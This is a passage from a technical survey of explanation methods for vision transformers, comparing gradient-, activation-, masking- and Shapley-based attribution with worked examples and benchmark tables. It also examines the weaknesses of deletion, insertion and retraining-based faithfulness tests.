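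Another partial remedy is to divide by a token's size, as Nguyen and colleagues did for Swin's corner tokens. TokenTM's ratio of lengths may have the same effect, because LayerNorm shrinks an overlong token before the network computes its value.

Leaving out the attention weights does not always solve the problem either. On SigLIP, a model that pools its patch tokens with a separate attention layer, every method that Bousselham and colleagues tried, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. They made an extra map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set to zero every location that scored above 0.8 in it. This removes the bright spots from the map but does not return their relevance to the patches it came from.

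## Gradient, activation and masking methods on the same models

Most of the methods covered so far rely on a transformer's attention maps or on special rules for its layers. Older attribution methods need neither and run on a ViT with little change. Integrated Gradients uses only gradients at the pixels, Grad-CAM uses the activations and gradients of one layer, and masking methods such as RISE and LIME use only the model's outputs. Relevance propagation takes less compute than most of these methods, but it is not clearly more faithful. On ViT-Base, a network trained to predict Shapley values did better than the 2021 LRP code on masking tests.

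### Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns x zero attribution, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

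Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually a black image, to the actual image x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). LRP has a similar conservation property, but it applies at every layer and needs no baseline image.

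Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. IG meets this condition because it uses only the function's gradients. LRP does not. In the earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4, AttnLRP's scores depended on the order of multiplication, whereas IG with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8 in either order.

Integrated gradients (IG) needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per map. With one step and a zero baseline, it reduces to gradient × input. GAE also uses only the gradient at the final state, and *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out this difference from IG.

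The baseline is a weakness of integrated gradients (IG), because a pixel that equals its baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels in an animal's fur score zero however much the model relied on them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) cites earlier evidence that IG maps can change significantly with the baseline colour.

The path can also produce misleading scores. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes a case where two features both matter but score zero because each feature's gradients cancel along the path. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ behaves this way at (1, 1). Removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1, but each feature's gradient is positive on the first half of the path and negative by the same amount on the second.

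On ViTs, IG maps are also noisy. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) ran IG on a ViT-Base with 200 steps and a black baseline. IG scored 0.535 when they inserted pixels from most to least important (higher is better) and 0.649 when they deleted them in that order (lower is better). IDGI, a variant that divides each change in the output according to squared gradients, scored 0.692 and 0.494. Their method, ERIG, scored 0.693 and 0.490, and its maps changed far less under small changes to the image.

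ERIG's stability has drawbacks. At each step it divides the change in the output among the pixels using positive weights, so it can't give one pixel a positive attribution and another a negative one in the same step. Its temperature setting also pushes the weights towards equality, and a completely uniform map would be useless despite being perfectly stable.

### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

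Grad-CAM came from convolutional networks, where each channel of a layer is a small image showing where some feature occurs. On a ViT, a program arranges the patch tokens in their 14 × 14 grid and treats each of the 768 entries of a token as a channel. Writing A_jk for channel k at patch j,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{jk}}, \qquad \text{map}_j = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{jk}\right).$$

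The usual target layer on a standard ViT is the first LayerNorm of the last block, whose patch tokens the class token can still attend to. The last block's output gives an empty map, because the gradients at its patch tokens are all zero. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a software guide, warns against using that output. Swin averages its final tokens, so its last output does work, but on a grid of only 7 × 7.

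Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over positions. This is harmless in a convolutional network that averages its final feature maps before a linear classifier, because each channel's gradient is the same at every position. In a ViT, the gradient varies with how each head attends to each patch. If a channel's gradient is +2 at one patch and −2 at another, the average is zero and Grad-CAM ignores the channel.

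Whether the method works at all can depend on the choice of layer. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, tested two layers on a ViT-Base that classified X-rays. In a deletion test, where lower is better, the method scored 0.681 with the LayerNorm target and 0.835 with the last attention weights, barely better than random at 0.847.

### Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values

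Occlusion slides a grey or black square over the image and records how far the class probability falls. On a ViT, one can instead hide each of the 196 patches in turn, which is a form of leave-one-out.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. They draw N random masks M_n, each close to 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it does not, and compute

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_n f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i) .$$

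RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid and enlarges them smoothly, because masking each pixel independently would need far more samples and could change the output erratically. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from this smoothing, a pixel's score is the mean prediction over the masks that keep it.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cuts the image into irregular regions called superpixels, hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original, and each region's coefficient is its score. The standard settings are 50 regions and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

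Shapley values add the patches one at a time and average each patch's effect over all possible orders. For d patches, with v(S) the output when only the set S is visible,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big) .$$

Suppose a picture has three patches: two each show a dog's ear, and the third shows a cat. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 when no patch is visible. Showing either ear or both adds 0.8 in total, and showing the cat subtracts 0.1. If RISE and LIME weight all eight combinations of visible and hidden patches equally, the methods score the patches as follows.

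| Method | Ear 1 | Ear 2 | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.7, the difference between the full image (0.8) and the empty one (0.1). LIME gives the same values here because no more than two patches interact and all the images count equally. RISE ranks the patches correctly but gives the cat a high positive score. Subtracting the mean prediction, 0.65, and doubling the result would recover LIME's numbers.

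All four methods depend on how one hides a patch. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image at random, the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". A ViT can drop the hidden patches' tokens instead, which is cleaner. When tokens were dropped from a small ViT, removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed its predictions faster than removing random regions. On the ResNet, where removal meant blacking out pixels, removing LIME's top regions changed predictions no faster than removing random ones.

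Jain and colleagues conclude that a ViT needs no retraining to handle missing patches. Covert and colleagues, who hid patches by masking them from attention, found this true only until about a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, predictions drifted noticeably further from those on the full image than they did in a model fine-tuned with masking. Covert and colleagues' measure was stricter because it compared all the class probabilities, while Jain and colleagues looked at the predicted class. The drift matters for RISE, which typically hides a large part of the image.

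### Training a network to predict Shapley values

An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible sets of patches, so Shapley values have to be estimated by sampling. KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method, needed between 300,000 and 1,200,000 model evaluations per image to converge on a ViT-Base, which took 30 minutes to 2 hours. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 2,000 altered images, which may have been far too few. Its loss to AttnLRP could therefore reflect sampling error rather than a weakness of Shapley values.

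Covert and colleagues avoid the sampling by training a second ViT, the explainer, to output the values directly. Their method, ViT Shapley, first fine-tunes a copy of the classifier to handle missing patches. It then shows the copy random sets S of patches and trains the explainer to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2\right],$$

with the scores constrained to add up to v(all) − v(∅). If the program draws the set sizes from a particular distribution, the exact Shapley values give the lowest possible loss, so nobody has to compute them for training. The average error is at most √(11.7(ℒ − ℒ*)) for 196 patches, where ℒ is the explainer's loss and ℒ* the lowest possible loss. Since ℒ* is unknown, the bound doesn't show how accurate a given explainer is. In a direct check against converged KernelSHAP values, the correlation was nearly 0.8 for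 the true class and nearly 0.7 for other classes.

The comparison uses ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The table shows the area under the probability curve as patches are inserted or deleted in order from most to least important. The LRP row uses the code that Chefer and colleagues released with their 2021 paper.

| Method | True class: insertion (higher is better) | True class: deletion (lower is better) | Other classes: insertion (higher is better) | Other classes: deletion (lower is better) |
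|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| LRP, 2021 code | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.093 | 0.001 |

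LRP was the best of the older methods on deletion for the true class, but it did worse than random for other classes. Covert and colleagues explain that the baselines' maps are often similar for every class. If the map for "parachute" marks the dog in an image, the test deletes the dog, which makes "parachute" more probable.

The comparison favours ViT Shapley because its explainer was trained with the same patch masking and the same fine-tuned classifier that the test uses. The explainer can also learn where evidence for a class usually lies and miss what is unusual about one image. Converged KernelSHAP values scored 0.589 on deletion over 100 images, so the estimates could still be improved.

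Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, train a classifier to explain its own predictions. They apply its final layer to every patch token as well as the class token, and train the patch outputs to match given attributions. They then take the difference in weights between this model and one trained only to classify, and add it to a third model. This improved explanations on ten datasets and largely preserved accuracy, but it changes the weights of the model being explained.

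### Cost, access and detail

| Method | Passes for one map | What it needs from the model | Finest score | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Rules for every type of layer | Pixel | Yes |
| Transformer Attribution | 1 forward, 2 backward | Rules for every type of layer, attention gradients | Patch | No |
| GAE | 1 forward, 1 backward | Attention maps and their gradients | Patch | No |
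| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Gradients at the input | Pixel | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Activations and gradients of one layer | Token | No |
| Occlusion | 197 forward, if it hides single patches | Outputs | Size of the square | Yes |
| RISE | Often thousands forward | Outputs | Coarse mask | No |
| LIME | 1,000 forward by default | Outputs | Superpixel | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | 300,000 or more forward to converge | Outputs | Patch | Yes |
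| ViT Shapley | 1 forward, after training | Weights and training images | Patch | Yes |

All of these methods can target a chosen class, although in practice their maps may not change much between classes. On the X-ray model, which needed a map for only one class, Covert and colleagues measured 10 milliseconds per image for ViT Shapley, 26 for Grad-CAM, 123 for IG with ten steps, 156 for the 2021 LRP code, 816 for hiding single patches and 8,171 for RISE. ViT Shapley also produces the maps for all classes in a single pass. Training its explainer took 0.8 days for ImageNette and 2.5 days for the X-rays, so it saves time only when someone needs many maps from the same model.

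### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, is the broadest comparison of these methods across architectures. It includes neither Transformer Attribution nor GAE, so it can't rank them against the rest. The eight networks are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with exact object outlines and five kinds of measure:

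- Localisation is the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. For some methods there is a second measure, the share of the total score that falls inside the exact outline.
- Instability measures how much the map changes under small changes to the image.
- Faithfulness correlation compares the scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of altering them. Faithfulness estimate is a related measure that masks 448 pixels at a time.
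- Concentration is high when a few pixels hold most of the score.
- Cost is the time per map.

ViT-B/16 was the only network that all 13 methods could run on. The results below are for that network, but the times are averages over all the networks each method ran on.

| Method | Peak in box | Score in outline | Instability | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Concentration | Time (ms) |
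|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 | −0.027 | −0.050 | 0.64 | 32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | – | 1.11 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.65 | 480 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.31 | 3.29 | −0.019 | −0.083 | 0.68 | 22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.004 | −0.034 | 0.41 | 21 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 | −0.026 | −0.039 | 0.78 | 40 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 1.42 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 33 |
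| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 | −0.001 | 0.013 | 0.71 | 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.59 | 24 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 | −0.023 | −0.120 | 0.13 | 41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 | −0.009 | −0.025 | 0.69 | 57 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | – | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.48 | 11,011 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.02 | 670 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 | −0.014 | −0.051 | 0.87 | 1,488 |

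SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. GradientSHAP is a sampling-based method related to integrated gradients (IG). Grad-CAM++ weights each position using higher-order derivatives.

AttnLRP ranked fourth on both the bounding-box test and stability. Rollout was the most stable method, but its maps were nearly flat, and their peaks fell inside the box hardly more often than a random point would (0.64 against 0.61).

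Random points do so well because the average box covers 59% of the image. Any compact map with its peak near the centre scores close to 1, and Grad-CAM reached 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2. When the object's exact outline replaced the box, Grad-CAM's scores on these networks fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, respectively, compared with 0.18 for a random map. On this outline test, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM led largely because the bounding-box test was saturated. This explanation does not hold for ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM still led clearly on the outline test with 0.56, though they did not run that test for AttnLRP or the masking methods.

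Method rankings on one architecture poorly predicted rankings on another. On the bounding-box test, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT. EfficientViT's linear attention spreads information evenly over the final grid, so Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, probably because its formula divides by a sum that can approach zero under global attention.

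A few images can dominate the instability averages. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had a median instability of 2.0 on ViT-B/16 but a mean of 18.1, with one image at 523. Plain Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in that rerun and 1.94 in the main test. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this difference to the implementation and target layer.

The benchmark gives almost no information about which method is most faithful. Faithfulness correlation showed no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). Each image's score came from only 20 trials, each altering 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. The spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25, close to the standard deviation of about 0.23 expected for correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. The faithfulness estimate separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark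 also takes the absolute value of every attribution score before evaluating it, so strong evidence against the class counts as support. This puts AttnLRP, IG and LIME at a disadvantage against Grad-CAM, which has no negative scores.

The times are also only a rough guide. SmoothGrad was faster than the saliency method, even though it needs several gradients rather than one. RISE took 0.67 seconds here and over 8 seconds in the tests by Covert and colleagues, who used 2,000 masks on an older graphics card and processed one at a time.

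## Tests that mask the image in order of relevance

Most of the faithfulness scores quoted so far come from deletion tests, which mask an image step by step in the order given by a saliency map and record how the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, masking the highest-scoring pixels should quickly destroy the prediction, while masking the lowest-scoring ones should barely affect it. The test doesn't require a person to judge whether the map looks right. Its main difficulty is that masked images are unusual, so the output may change because of the mask itself as well as the loss of what it covers.

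### From a heatmap to a score

Chefer and colleagues ran the test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It has these steps:

1. Compute a map for each image with the unchanged ViT-Base, and enlarge it so that every pixel has a score.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Mask the top 10% and record the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.
4. Mask larger and larger shares, up to 90%, and record the accuracy each time.
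5. Plot accuracy against the share masked, and take the area under the curve between 10% and 90%.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 from the lowest score upwards.

The 2021 paper calls the two orders positive and negative perturbation. Other papers call them MoRF ("most relevant first") and LeRF ("least relevant first"). A lower score is better for MoRF and a higher score for LeRF.

Here is a short example with invented accuracies, in percent.

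| Share of pixels masked | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 16.8 |
| Least relevant first | 80 | 76 | 70 | 58 | 30 | 51.8 |
| Random order | 78 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 42.8 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.2 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the first row,

$$0.2 \times (45 + 22.5 + 11.5 + 5) = 16.8 .$$

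Dividing the area by the width of the range, 0.8, would give the average accuracy, 21%, and would not change the ranking of methods. The random order has only one row because reversing it makes no difference.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first. If both tests fill masked pixels the same way, this is the least-relevant-first test run in reverse, as *READ* (2026) points out. Masking the least relevant 30% of pixels leaves the same image as restoring the most relevant 70%. *Learn to Rank* (2026) scores methods on ViT-B/16 with deletion, insertion, and the two tests from 2021. Because the two pairs of tests largely overlap, a method that wins on both has less support than it would from four independent tests.

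### The results of 2021

These are the areas for maps of the predicted class, with the difference between the two tests added.

| Method, on ViT-Base | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
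| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |

Chefer and colleagues report that their method performs best on both tests "by a large margin". But on the second test, rollout is only 1.06 points behind, even though it does not use the class. Rollout scores better than partial LRP on the second test but worse on the first.

Masking the most relevant pixels first tests whether the model's prediction depends on them, while masking the least relevant first tests whether the remaining pixels are enough to preserve it. The second test therefore favours broad maps that cover the whole object, even if they are not class-specific.

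Full LRP's two scores are almost equal, so its ranking of the pixels was little better than a random order. Grad-CAM's low scores may be partly due to how Chefer and colleagues applied it. They used the class token at the last attention layer as the feature map, and Covert and colleagues later found that Grad-CAM's deletion score on a ViT depends heavily on the layer.

With 50,000 images, the sampling error of an accuracy is at most about 0.2 points, so even the gap of 0.41 between rollout and partial LRP on the first test is unlikely to be pure chance. The design of the test is a larger source of uncertainty, which more images would not reduce.

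### Later deletions depend on earlier ones

When the test masks the second 10% of pixels, the image has already lost the first 10%, so the drop at each step measures what the newly masked pixels add once everything ranked above them is gone, rather than their importance. In the earlier example, either of a dog's ears is enough for the model to predict "dog". If a map ranks the left ear first and the right ear second, masking the left ear changes nothing, and masking the right ear then makes the model stop predicting "dog". Swapping the two ears in the ranking would make the left ear look decisive instead.

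The test also tries only one of an enormous number of possible mask sequences. Once accuracy is close to zero, the order of the remaining pixels hardly affects the score. In the invented example, accuracy is down to 8% when 70% of the pixels are masked, so reordering the last 30% would barely change the area of 16.8.

The area under a curve also doesn't show where along the curve a method does well. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares learned masks with occlusion, and the masks have better areas for both deletion and insertion. But occlusion's curves are steeper at the start, and the masks overtake it only after about 20% of the pixels have been removed or restored. Occlusion is therefore the better choice here for finding the few most important pixels.

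### Masked images are unlike the training data

A model trained on whole photographs has seldom processed one with thousands of grey pixels, so when masking lowers its accuracy, the cause may be the missing information or the strange appearance of what is left. This is called the out-of-distribution objection. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same architecture trained from scratch on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

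They also tested the effect on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the worst ranking look fairly good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

ViTs are much more robust to missing patches than convolutional networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set random 16 × 16 patches to zero. With half of the patches masked, the small DeiT model kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. The base DeiT model still scored 37% with 90% of the patches masked. With half masked, its final class token had a correlation of 0.77 with the token for the original image, compared with 0.13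 for the corresponding features of ResNet-50.

This weakens the out-of-distribution objection for ViTs but creates another problem. The small DeiT's accuracy on intact images is close to 80%. If it keeps 70% when half the patches are removed at random, even a perfect map can beat random removal by only about ten points at that stage of the least-relevant-first test. This narrow range may partly explain why rollout and Transformer Attribution score so similarly. In the most-relevant-first test, even a good map may not lower accuracy much, because a ViT can often still recognise an object after its most useful patches are removed.

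Masking also distorts the predictions of some ViTs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to detect brain tumours in MRI scans. In one example, the model correctly predicted "tumor" for the full scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Masking generally shifted its predictions towards "healthy". In a deletion test on such a model, accuracy on scans with tumours would fall however the saliency map ranked the patches, while accuracy on healthy scans would hardly change.

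### The fill can decide the winner

Masking a pixel means replacing its value with another, and no replacement is neutral. For example, a linear model might score "dog" from two pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weight in the score for "dog" | +2 | −3 |
| Change in the score if painted black | −1.8 | +0.6 |
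| Change in the score if painted white | +0.2 | −2.4 |

A map that ranks pixel 1 first does better in the deletion test with a black fill and worse with a white fill. This is because the model uses the brightness of pixel 1 and the darkness of the other pixel as evidence, and each fill removes only one of the two.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models with a fill of zero, the best order ranks pixels by value × weight. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all give that order for a linear model. A second proof, for a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods, but it has a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so adding it to a pixel with a large positive weight raises the score, and the gradient's order gives the worst deletion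 result. The broader conclusion that the fill affects which methods can perform best still holds, because the best order under this noise depends on the weights alone.

Picard and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence for ViTs. They ranked attribution methods on a pretrained ViT with 16-pixel patches, using 6,000 explanations and nine fills, including black, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much between fills that they call the test unreliable, as they did for ResNet-50. The insertion ranking was a little more stable, but it depended on the fill more than it did on ResNet-50. They plot these changes but give no rank correlations, so it is hard to say how large the changes are. They took their methods from a general-purpose software library, so the experiment doesn't show whether Transformer Attribution would keep its lead over rollout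 with another fill.

Insertion appears stable, but on ResNet-50 about 80% of its score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, as measured using the network's own features. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it rewards methods that restore a recognisable picture in a few steps.

Many recent papers report the difference between the two orders of removal, as Su and Luo do for BiCAM. Earlier work proposed this difference to reduce the influence of the fill. Picard and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with ten fills and twelve methods, and found that the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill.

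A simple precaution is to choose the fill in advance and repeat the test with another one. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for a state-space image model, using the mean colour as the main fill and a blurred copy of the image as the second. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list sensitivity to the reference value among the known failures of attribution methods and ask authors to report such choices.

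### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels must have held information that the remaining pixels could not replace. The new network was trained on images altered in the same way, so their unfamiliarity does not explain the drop.

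Retraining takes a lot of computation, because every attribution method needs its own training run at every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and repeated each training run five times. A more basic objection is that the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. If the original network recognised dogs by their leads, a faithful map would mark the lead. With the leads masked, the new network could learn to recognise dogs by their heads instead, and its accuracy would barely fall.

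Retraining also introduces a bias. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the dog's outline, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values, and for one attribution method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full images. A good map can therefore do badly in ROAR because the retrained network can still infer the class from the mask.

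Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. They smoothed existing maps with a Gaussian filter, which doesn't use the model and so can't add information about it. The smoothed maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because masking with a smooth map removes solid blocks, whose content can't be inferred from neighbouring pixels. On a dataset of birds, a network reached 71% accuracy when trained on images with half their pixels removed at random, but only 28% when a single random rectangle covered the same area.

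Song and colleagues ran these experiments on convolutional networks, but the bias also matters for comparing methods on ViTs. GAE and Transformer Attribution score whole patches and produce smooth maps, whereas LRP propagated to the pixels produces grainy ones. ROAR would probably favour the smooth maps just because they are smooth.

### Blurring, interpolation and inpainting

A more natural fill makes the masked image less strange and avoids retraining. The simplest choice is to blur the masked region. Jain and colleagues reduced the bias in convolutional networks this way, but could still roughly recognise the objects in completely blurred pictures. A test that uses blurring can miss a region's importance because much of the region is still visible.

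Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, a program solves their equations together because they are linked. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily detect which pixels are artificial. The ROAD ("remove and debias") test uses this fill without retraining the network.

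Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network. With a fixed fill, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave almost unrelated rankings of the methods (a correlation of 0.01). In an experiment with retraining, one version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were. With the interpolated fill and no retraining, the correlation between the two orders rose to 0.58. The results agreed well with those from retrained networks (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), and the test took less than 1% of ROAR's running time.

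A consistent ranking is not necessarily correct, though. When Song and colleagues repeated their smoothing experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the masked region with plausible content. This can put back the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map marks the snow, the test masks it, and the inpainting model paints new snow based on the surroundings. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

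One proposal is to compute a fill for each model by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the final classifier as close to zero as possible. This fill removes information more effectively than the usual ones and stays closer to the training data. But the search may not find the best image, and a better fill by this measure does not guarantee a more accurate ranking of methods.

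Sridhar and colleagues keep the same fill and correct the model's output instead. They train a linear layer on top of the logits so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the original answer for the full image. This reduced the tumour classifier's drift towards "healthy", though retraining the whole model reduced it further. Across all their medical datasets, which also include text and tables of patient data, the correction often did better than retraining. The correction is risky in a deletion test, because the layer is trained to reproduce the original answer even when the mask has covered the evidence for it. The layer also needs m² + m parameters for m classes, which is six for two classes but over a million for ImageNet.

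### Removing tokens instead of pixels

A deletion test on a ViT doesn't need replacement pixels for the masked patches if it drops their tokens, as Jain and colleagues did when they tested LIME. The program adds the position vectors to all the tokens, then deletes those of the masked patches before the first layer, so the remaining tokens still encode their original positions in the image.

Jain and colleagues compared deleting tokens with blacking out pixels on the same small ViT. With either method, the ViT was much less biased than a ResNet, and deleting tokens worked better. They concluded that a ViT needs no retraining because a copy trained with half of its tokens missing at random behaved much like the original. They present this as an adaptation of ROAR, which trains a separate network on the masks of each attribution method. Their test is milder because random masks, unlike those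 from an attribution method, can't reveal the class by their shape.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and describes discarding tokens as free of this bias. That claim is too strong, because Covert and colleagues found drift once more than a quarter of the patches were missing. A deletion test normally removes up to 90% of the patches, so most of its curve lies beyond that point. Fine-tuning one copy of the model on random masks reduces the drift and takes far less compute than ROAR, but the test again measures a slightly different model.

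Deleting tokens also limits the test to whole patches. A method that scores individual pixels has to add up its scores within each patch, which discards its finer detail. This is partly an advantage for comparing methods, because every method then removes regions of the same shape, and neither smooth nor grainy maps benefit from their texture. Token deletion is hard to apply to models such as Swin, whose windows and merging steps need a complete grid of tokens.

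## Tests that compare the size of a score with the size of its effect

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores in a saliency map. Suppose one map gives the two halves of a dog 51% and 49% of the relevance, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The test masks pixels in the same order for both maps, so they get the same result, although the second implies a far larger difference.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), a test that takes the size of the scores into account. Wu also led the work on TokenTM. Faithfulness Correlation, an older measure from the benchmark of thirteen methods, also uses the size of the scores. Both tests still depend on masking, and their results sometimes conflict with those of deletion tests.

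### How SaCo works

1. Compute a map for the predicted class, rank the pixels by score, and divide them into K groups of equal size. With K = 10 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each group covers about the area of 20 patches.
2. Add up the scores in each group.
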